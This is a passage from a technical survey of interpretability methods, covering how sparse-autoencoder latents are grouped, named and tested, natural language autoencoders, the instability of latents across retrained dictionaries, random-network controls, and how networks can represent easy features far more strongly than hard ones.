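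Suppose that, in a cluster of dangerous requests, a group of latents for refusals scores −0.30, while its average elsewhere is 0.05. The difference of −0.35 suggests that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Comparing the cluster with other pairs removes general effects, such as chosen responses being longer and therefore activating more latents. The profile in step 1 leaves out which response people chose, because otherwise the clusters would already contain the preference that step 4 is meant to detect.

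Across groups, the predicted change matched the change in the trained model's responses with an $R^2$ of 0.9. Training also lowered the model's score on a safety test, as expected from examples in which the chosen response complied with a dangerous request. This is good evidence that the groups are useful, and it doesn't depend on their names. But the same SAE measured both the prediction and the result, so anything it fails to represent would be missing from both.

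A second version starts from the prompts and groups the latents using a singular value decomposition of the table. Each latent's position consists of its coordinates on 128 modes, multiplied by the full singular values, as in a biplot designed for studying features. Bhalla and colleagues scale these positions to length one and cluster them with k-means. This version reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. They suggest that the score is lower because many of its prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

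### Four groups in a driving model

Latents can also be grouped in a model that reads no text, which makes the result easier to check. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained a network to plan a car's path from a camera image, the car's movements over the last four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They trained an SAE on the vector from which the network calculates possible paths, and linked two latents if the correlation between their on–off patterns was above 0.35. The linked latents formed four groups of 64, 36, 34 and 27 latents.

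Each scene was assigned to the group with the highest average activation. One group matched left turns, one matched right turns and two matched driving straight, so the group alone gave the correct route instruction for 98.3% of scenes. The two groups for driving straight differed in speed. The scenes that most activated one had an average speed about one standard deviation below the overall mean, while those that most activated the other averaged about one standard deviation above it.

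Gagvani and colleagues did not use the instruction or the speed to form the groups, so the match reflects how the latents fire together. It is less surprising because the network receives both as inputs. The accuracies for the three instructions were 99.8%, 92.9% and 86.4%, which together imply that between 78% and 89% of scenes involved driving straight. Always answering "straight" would be correct that often, so the accuracy for turns is more informative than the overall figure.

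### Co-activation or direction

Like both of those studies, O'Neill and colleagues link latents that fire on the same inputs, but they look for hierarchies. They divide the number of abstracts that activate both latents by the number that activate one of them, keep the strongest links that don't form a loop, and point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. This produces a "feature family", with a general parent and more specific children. In the smallest astronomy SAE, a parent typically occurred with its children about 11 times as often as the children occurred with each other.

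Grouping by direction uses the decoder instead. Two latents are similar if the angle between $d_i$ and $d_j$ is small, even if no text activates both. The recipes and histories show how much the measures can differ:

| Pair of latents | Mutual information | Correlation | Share of texts in common | Cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, soup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Instructions, past events | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
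| Bread, instructions | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Mutual information links the bread and soup latents because each fires exactly when the other doesn't. It scores such a pair as highly as two latents that always fire together. This matters less for rare latents. If two latents each fire on 1% of texts and never together, their normalised mutual information is only 0.002. With common latents, a group may include things that rarely occur together, so the sign of the correlation is worth checking.

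Bread and instructions occur together in cookbooks, so counting shared texts links them. But their directions are at right angles, so this link doesn't show which texts the network places close together. Comparing directions links bread with soup, which explains why the two recipes are neighbours although they share only one active latent. Instructions and past events point in opposite directions and together define the two clusters. A search for small angles alone would separate them, so an analyst should also look for opposite directions.

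Co-activation is therefore the better guide to what a group of texts contains, while direction better explains why their representations are close. However, when O'Neill and colleagues used direction to match latents between SAEs of different sizes, some latents shared little meaning with their closest match. Comparing directions also relies on dictionaries that training may change.

### From a number to a name

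Naming a latent normally takes three steps. A program collects texts that activate it, a language model writes a description of the latent from those texts, and a second language model call uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. O'Neill and colleagues showed GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated the latent most strongly and some that didn't activate it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then received the description and six other abstracts, three of which activated the latent, and rated its confidence that each one did. The median correlation between this confidence and whether the abstract activated the latent was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning, depending on the SAE. Smaller SAEs scored higher, probably because their latents are broader and easier to describe.

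A name can be too broad and still pass a test of whether it predicts which texts activate a latent. Suppose a latent fires only on texts about bread but is named "food". The name is correct for every text that activates the latent. If only 1% of the other texts are about food, it is also correct for 99% of those, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 99.5%. If the other texts are all about soup, the name is wrong for all of them and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a harder test of this kind, using texts that don't activate the latent but do activate another with a similar decoder direction.

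A name can also fit only the strongest examples. If a latent fires on 1,000 texts about baking and the 50 strongest are about sourdough, a language model that sees the top five will probably name the latent "sourdough", which describes only 5% of those 1,000 texts. To reduce this problem, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* draws examples from the top and from all four quarters of the activation range, both to write the description and to test it.

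The instructions for judging names in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) warn against vague words such as "things" or "terms", long comma-separated lists, and descriptions of a whole sentence's topic when the latent fires on one particular phrase. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), some latents that fire on a noun stop firing when an adjective comes before it, so a latent named "dog" might not fire for some kinds of dog. Automatic descriptions may be somewhat less accurate for these latents.

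### Tests that a rule can pass without the name

The tests can be easier than they look. Xupeng Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their names. In one common test, called fuzzing, a language model sees a short excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the name. Excerpts that activate the latent are usually 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token is nearly always marked in these excerpts and almost never marked in the others.

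Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. For 500 random latents of GPT-2 small, an early language model, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the names, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used them. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were placed randomly, the rule would score 0.880 and win only about half of the individual comparisons. But a rule that just counts the marks, regardless of their position, still scores 0.969.

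The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the middle token in the few excerpts where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 isn't evidence for a name when a rule that ignores the name scores higher on the same excerpts.

Chen therefore cut excerpts from ordinary text at random positions and used simulation, a test in which a model predicts the activation at every token. A commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the correct names, and 0.013 when the names were shuffled among the latents. An open model scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The names contain information, but less than the usual scores suggest. Shuffling is an easy control that would be just as useful for cluster names.

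### Descriptions without a dictionary

Two recent methods leave out the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with a paragraph of English. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce $h$. Training minimises

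$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2 ,$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Since a choice of words has no gradient, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that allow a better reconstruction more likely. The finished models explain between 60% and 80% of the variance.

This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on Claude's summaries of the original texts. The descriptions keep that style through the later training, but they still contain many false claims. According to the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the claims that the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those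 that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave a detail.

The post also reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the initial summaries were deliberately false. After training, 99.3% of this system's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a system that started from ordinary summaries. One reason may be that the false summaries usually quoted the text's last token correctly. A system trained on summaries of only the last token explained 67%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate. The system that started from ordinary summaries was also unreliable, and its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

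These descriptions may partly work by identifying an activation without describing what it contains, as a shelf mark does for a library book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version of the method whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws the same distinction.

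Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the claims in the descriptions more accurate by adding 50 training steps that reward true statements and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Longer training did not always help either. The ability to tell when a book was written, for example, improved early and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving.

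To name a cluster, an analyst could describe a sample of its members and keep only the themes that recur. This would fit the finding of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that claims are more often true if they also appear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The analyst could also describe the vector between two cluster centres. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to differences between activations, though mainly to compare a model with a retrained version of itself. However, averaging activations to find a cluster's centre can obscure some information. When Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of text, information present at every token survived, but a secret word represented mostly at one position became harder to recover.

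The other method starts from candidate phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) turns each phrase into a direction, then ranks the phrases by scoring their directions against the activation. As a check, it tests whether the ranking changes when the phrases stay the same but the activation is different. An analyst could use such a ranking to choose between names for a cluster, such as "instructions" and "cooking", but the method can't find a name that isn't on the list.

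### From an active latent to a cause

Suppose latent 4,117 is far more active in a cluster of recipes than elsewhere, and its name, "instructions", passes every test. As with the labels for clusters of images, this association doesn't show whether the instructions caused the grouping. Recipes also contain quantities, short lines and kitchen words, and the latent may respond to any of these.

Changing the latent directly doesn't show what it responds to either. In the bread and soup example, setting the instructions latent to zero moves the bread recipe from (4.8, 1.4, 3) to (4.8, 1.4, 0), exactly on the border between the clusters. This follows from the decoder's arithmetic and would happen whatever the latent responds to. Interventions are more informative about how a change affects the output. O'Neill and colleagues raised one latent and lowered another in the embedding of a search query,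 and the search returned papers that fitted the change. At the same similarity to the original query, this was about 20% more accurate than rewriting the query in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", and added the resulting difference to the activations. The poem changed accordingly about half the time.

To close the gap, a researcher has to change the property in the text and run the network again. For the bread recipe, they could rewrite "Mix the flour and water" as "She mixed the flour and water", keeping the quantities and line breaks the same. If instructions caused the grouping, the latent should become less active and the representation should move towards the histories, perhaps into their cluster. The researcher also needs to test a second edit that removes the quantities but keeps the instructions, which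 should leave the representation where it is. Both edits need to have these effects across many texts, since any single rewrite changes other things as well.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does something similar for images. It changes one attribute at a time and checks whether the matching latents respond in the right direction while the others stay the same. Larger dictionaries could do worse on this test, so more latents don't guarantee more accurate names.

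The driving model is the clearest case because its inputs are separate and easy to swap. Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with each of the three route instructions and two histories of movement, including combinations that would be rare on the road. The instruction alone accounted for 26.1% of the variance in the latents, the history for 24.0% and the image for 14.3%. Most of the rest came from combinations of inputs. Because the other inputs stayed fixed while one changed, the results show that the instruction and the history affect the latents, so their match with the four groups is unlikely to be a coincidence. The exact shares depend on the values chosen, and history would have accounted for less if the two histories had been more alike. Counting how often a new instruction moves a scene from one group to another would test the groups more directly.

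They also edited the images. Changing a traffic light from green to red strongly affected a few latents and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. They then raised individual latents directly. The effect on braking agreed in direction with the effect of the image edits in 61% of cases (chance would give 50%), and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.17. Many latents that respond to a red light therefore do little to make the car brake.

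For language models, reading the activations may not replace such experiments. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether a description of its activations could reveal if the hint had caused a wrong answer. None of their attempts to improve the method clearly helped. They identified the answers the hint had caused by removing it and running the model again.

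## Learned features that change when the dictionary is retrained

Each latent belongs to a single trained dictionary. If retraining produced the same latents in a different order, an analyst could match them and carry over their names. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how often this works.

### The same activations from two random starts

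Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, maximising the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

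Only 42% of the latents met this condition. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. The matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because in a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

With seven more SAEs added to the first two, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in a test of whether it predicts which texts activate the latent. Its assigned partner fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. An analyst with only the second dictionary could not have used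 the citation latent to explain a cluster of legal texts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of them. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The 75% average doesn't contradict the 42%, because their rule for matching latents ignores the encoder, and they used a different model and layer, with half as many latents.

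Longer training makes latents more likely to reappear when the dictionary is retrained, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between dictionaries after longer training, but less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more latents active at once.

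### Common latents and rare ones

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found a much larger gap between common and rare latents. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on CLIP and three other models that put images and text in one space. They then matched the latents from different runs and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched latents. Stability was 0.16 for all the latents but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average activation. If those 512 have the same matches in both calculations, the remaining 3,584 average about 0.05.

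The 512 common latents account for 99% of the total activation, so Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the core of the dictionary is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

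This is less reassuring for small clusters than for large ones. A cluster that contains 0.5% of the images could depend entirely on latents from the remaining 1% of the activation, and small, unexpected clusters are often the ones an analyst most wants to explain. How often a latent fires doesn't reliably predict whether it will reappear after retraining, since Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that fired more often than latents with a counterpart in every run.

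### "Weekday", or "Monday" and "other weekdays"

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. In their review of earlier work, Paulo and Belrose describe two ways this happens. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller one. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied, the general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

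Suppose one cluster contains 100 staff emails, each of which mentions one weekday, and another contains 100 recipes that mention none. Monday appears in 60 of the emails. One dictionary has a latent for weekdays, and a second has one for Monday and one for the other weekdays. All three latents have the same decoder direction and an activation of 1 when they fire:

| Dictionary | Latent | Average in emails | Average in recipes | Share of the gap between the centres |
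|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weekday | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Second | Monday | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| Second | Other weekdays | 0.4 | 0 | 40% |

Both dictionaries account for the whole gap. An analyst using the first would say that the emails form a cluster because they mention weekdays, while the top latent in the second suggests that they do so because they mention Mondays. If a language model names the last latent from examples that mention only Tuesday to Friday, it may well call it "weekday", and the analyst would then wrongly conclude that only 40 of the emails mention a weekday.

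Absorption can arise because it makes the activations sparser. If the network represents "weekday" as (1, 0) and "Monday" as (0, 1), an email about Monday is at (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both to represent the email, with a total activation of 2. A single latent that points along (0.71, 0.71) produces the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Training that rewards few or small activations therefore favours the single latent, and the general "weekday" latent stops activating on text about Monday. The new latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both original directions, just enough to match either at a threshold of 0.7.

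Adding the contributions of "Monday" and "other weekdays" recovers the first dictionary's explanation, but the analyst has to know which latents to add. Comparing decoder directions would link these two latents, but counting the texts they share would not.

### Stable subspaces with unstable latents

Latents from two dictionaries can also fail to match without any splitting. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a direction in a plane, like the hour hand of a 24-hour clock. One dictionary has latents for midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and another has latents for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. Either can represent every time exactly by combining at most two latents. The closest latents from the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. For a cluster of texts about 10 a.m., the first dictionary gives 1.15 units of "8 a.m." and 0.58 of "4 p.m.",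 while the second gives 1.15 units of "noon" and 0.58 of "4 a.m."

The plane is the same in both dictionaries. The data determine the plane but not its axes, as with the rotations of the linear network's hidden layer. Both dictionaries support "time of day" as an explanation.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although their shared plane was recoverable. A crowded subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable.

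In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable latents from one run also approximated the space of unstable latents in another run well. But that space is large, with an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions the directions use) of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Even a random subspace of that size would contain around 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. The space may therefore be reproducible but not specific enough to explain one cluster.

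Smaller groups of latents are easier to interpret. Clarke's *Compositionality and Ambiguity* reports latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b that occur together and span interpretable subspaces. Some combine to express a meaning, while others help resolve an ambiguous word. Most of these latents can still be interpreted individually. The groups are smaller and less common in larger dictionaries, so a group may not survive a change in dictionary size. Comparing the same groups across seeds would show whether their subspaces are more stable than their latents.

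### Matching by activation and by effect

One-to-one matching has to give the "weekday" latent a single partner, which leaves either "Monday" or "other weekdays" without one. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, avoid this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution of weight onto another. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's mean squared activation. Moving weight from latent $j$ in one dictionary to latent $k$ in the other costs

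$$c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho_{jk}), \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}} ,$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their activations on the same text. The cost is 0 if the activations are always proportional and 2 if the latents never fire together.

For the emails, the plan moves 60% of the weight of "weekday" to "Monday" and 40% to "other weekdays". The average transport cost is 0.56, even though the split loses nothing that the first dictionary represented. The fractions are therefore more useful than the cost for finding which new features replaced an old one.

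Suvorikova and colleagues give a real example from a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different runs both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. The second latent covers nearly everything the first does, and its weight is 1.8 times as large. Calling the two matched or unmatched would hide this difference.

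The result also depends on the texts and a setting that smooths the plan. Across larger models, latents that held only 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost of matching the dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that a large fraction doesn't prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use optimal transport to compare pairs of latents. They describe each latent by the representations on which it fires most strongly, and measure how far one latent's set of representations would have to move to match the other's. They match latents between layers this way, but the same comparison could apply to dictionaries trained from different seeds.

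To find out whether matched latents do the same thing, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removes each one from an image network and compares the changes in the output. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first latent and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2} ,$$

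where both sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents to a dictionary with random decoder directions. The dictionaries learned from only 4,000 images, so these percentages may not hold for larger training sets.

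Li also compares what the two latents add at the layer where the SAE reads the activations. The error there is $1+r^2-2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine of their directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of their activations and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. For any $r$, the error is at least $1-(c\rho)^2$. A pair with a cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if both latents fire on the same inputs. An error of 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. This comparison takes less compute, and it predicted the wrong result for at most 1.3% of the matched pairs in each setting on the first set of test images, so the usual threshold of 0.7 looks too low for replacing one latent with another.

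Splitting causes failures here too. In the email example, removing "Monday" instead of "weekday" gives an error of 0.4 at that layer, removing "other weekdays" gives 0.6, and removing both gives zero. Li therefore also tests replacements made from several latents, which suits cluster explanations better than requiring a single replacement latent.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

Even when a feature has a good name and a close match, the network may not have learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model name a sample of latents from each SAE, then scored the names by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

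The scores from the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but differed more clearly for smaller models. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector at the input, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The two controls suggest that readable latents can come from the input vectors. In an ordinary transformer, a word starts with the same vector each time, even if the weights are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that the random layers may preserve this structure or even add to it. An SAE can then find a latent for "flour" in an untrained network.

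Giving a latent a name that passes a test is not enough to support the common conclusion that the network learned the named feature, because the random networks had readable latents without any learning. The name shows only that the latent responds to a recognisable pattern in the texts, and that pattern may come from the texts themselves.

The scores did not reflect some differences between the trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly still fired on only one or a few. A latent that fires on many differently worded instructions is therefore better evidence of learning than one that fires only on the word "mix".

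Gerasimov and colleagues found that a much smaller share of latents was stable in a randomly initialised GPT-2 than in a trained one, even though some latents in the random model still had descriptions with high scores. Checking stability can therefore reveal a problem that description scores miss. Stability does not prove learning either, since some stable latents in the trained model responded to a single word.

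The most direct control for clusters is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If recipes and histories still form the same clusters, with similar latents, training is not needed to explain the grouping. If the clusters appear only in the trained network, the explanation should focus on what training changed.

### More stable dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that consistency between runs should be a main criterion for judging SAEs. They report that SAEs, including those using TopK, can be highly consistent with suitable choices of architecture and training. Paulo and Belrose, however, found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs with a penalty on total activation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*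 (2024) reported robust results across two seeds, which may be partly because, as Paulo and Belrose note, it used smaller dictionaries without TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
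| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several numbers of active latents | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more stable designs explain less of the variance. To avoid this trade-off, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. The method requires training several dictionaries first. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions can still be useful for reconstruction.

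Archetypal SAEs instead tie their latents to examples from the training data. They were developed for image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. Li also cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that attributes their stability to how training starts and how researchers measure stability.

Retraining with the same random seed gives the same dictionary, but this stability is uninformative because the latents are no better. Paulo and Belrose learned that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, all started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group was so successful at matching latents between layers.

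Because of this instability, Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the network uses. Such a division is enough to explain many clusters, provided the analyst shows which parts of the explanation depend on the dictionary.

### What to report with a cluster explanation

An analyst should report how many seeds they used, because a few matches are weak evidence. If a latent reappears in all four further runs, its true rate of reappearance could still be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. If it reappears in all ten of ten further runs, the lower limit rises to 74%.

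Analysts should also report the dictionary's size and results from at least one smaller and one larger dictionary. If "weekday" splits into "Monday" and "other weekdays", they can add the two features' contributions and check whether the total matches the original contribution of "weekday".

Researchers should report the matching rate for the latents in the explanation as well as for the whole dictionary, along with the matching rule and threshold. Suppose three latents account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the gap between two clusters, and only the first has a match in every run. Then 70% of the explanation is reproducible at the level of single latents, even if the whole dictionary has a matching rate of 42%. Matching the other two latents as a group may reproduce some of the remaining 30%.

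The random-network control should use the same texts, clustering algorithm, dictionary size and naming test as the original analysis. The analyst should report both whether the clusters reappear and how well the names score.

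## A network that computes two features but clusters by one

An explanation of a cluster can hold up when the network is retrained and compared with a random one, yet still be misleading about what the network computes. It covers only the features that produce the clusters, and the network may compute others that barely affect them. Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this with tasks they had designed, so they knew in advance which features each network had to compute.

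Their basic network reads 32 binary inputs (64, according to the appendix) and gives two answers. The easy answer repeats one input, $A$. The hard answer is 1 if the sum of four other inputs is odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2 .$$

The remaining inputs are noise. The second answer is hard because changing any one of its four inputs reverses it, and knowing only three of them gives no information about it. In the main runs, Lampinen and colleagues copied $A$ to four input positions so that both features involved four inputs. This slightly widened the differences described below, which also appeared with a single copy.

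The network has four hidden layers and computes both answers from the 64 units of the last one, the penultimate layer. After training, it gave both answers correctly for every held-out input. Yet a PCA plot of the penultimate layer shows two clusters, one for $A = 0$ and one for $A = 1$, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. An analyst with only this plot would probably conclude that the network detects $A$ and little else.

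### How much of the spread a feature explains

To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues use the feature's value to predict the representation. With $h(x)$ as the representation and $f(x)$ as the feature's value, both measured from their averages, they fit the linear prediction $W f(x)$ and calculate

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - W f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2} .$$

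This is the fraction of the representation's variance that the feature explains. It is 1 if the feature's value fully determines the representation and 0 if it doesn't help predict the representation. They fit $W$ on one set of inputs and calculate $R_f^2$ on another, so a useless feature can score slightly below 0.

For a feature with two values, the best prediction is the average representation of the inputs that share a value. If a proportion $p$ of inputs has the feature and $d$ is the vector between the two averages, the formula becomes

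$$R_f^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert^2} .$$

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one around 5%. Each feature splits the inputs evenly, so $p$ is the same for both, and the roughly tenfold difference in variance means the vector $d$ is about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as long for the easy feature.

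A made-up layer with two units shows how the network can still get both answers right. The first unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The easy feature then explains 90% of the variance and the hard one 10%. K-means with $k = 2$ splits the inputs by the easy feature, because each input is then at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, compared with 9 if the split were by the hard feature. But the sign of the second unit still gives the hard answer without error. The output layer can make the two answers equally confident by giving the second unit three times the weight of the first.

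With $k = 4$, k-means would find all four combinations in this invented layer. They are harder to find in the real network, where up to 45% of the variance comes from neither feature. The hard feature appeared on the third principal component in that network. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature appeared one component later for each easy feature added, reaching the sixth component with four easy features. t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly than the first two components did, but with four easy features, the hard feature would have been difficult to notice without labels.

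Looking at single units doesn't avoid the problem. Most units respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one usually carry more about the easy one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may also miss weak features, because they are trained to reconstruct as much of the variance as possible. The SAE of Bhalla and colleagues left enough unexplained that it could have missed a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance.

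### Why the easy feature is stronger

One cause is the order of learning, which also separated broad categories from narrow ones in the linear network. Even before training, a linear classifier can decode the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's share of the variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, and grows fastest while the network is learning the hard feature.

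Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of order by training some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much variance the two features explained, but the easy feature still explained more.

They then tested whether the hard feature looks weak because a network can compute it in several ways. For example, a network can compute the simpler feature "exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1" by checking that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check separately for "$X$ but not $Y$" and "$Y$ but not $X$", then combine the results. The two methods produce different intermediate activations, and the final answer alone may predict either set poorly.

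Four binary inputs have 16 possible patterns. Lampinen and colleagues gave each pattern its own indicator and predicted the representation from all 16 indicators. This captures any activity that depends only on the four inputs, however the network combines them. When the network learned both features together, the gap stayed large even by this measure. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard inputs explained slightly more than the easy feature.

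The gap therefore seems to come from both learning order and the number of possible methods. However, the second comparison favours the hard feature, because the 16 patterns also capture activity that reflects $W$ alone, not the sum. In an untrained network, these patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

How often a feature occurs also matters. In networks trained to compute two easy and two hard features, one of each kind was present in 50% of inputs and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones, although the networks computed all four perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features effectively receive more training updates and are therefore learned earlier.

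But part of this difference may come from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a common feature and 0.09 for a rare one. With the same vector $d$ and the same total variance, a rare feature would explain only 36% as much of that variance as a common one. Comparing the lengths of the vectors would show whether the network also learns to represent rare features more weakly.

Deeper networks and smaller starting weights widened the gap, while layer width had little effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could reverse the gap. With moderate dropout and Adam, a common training algorithm, the hard feature ended up slightly stronger, but with plain gradient descent the easy feature remained stronger.

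### The strongest feature depends on the layer and the task

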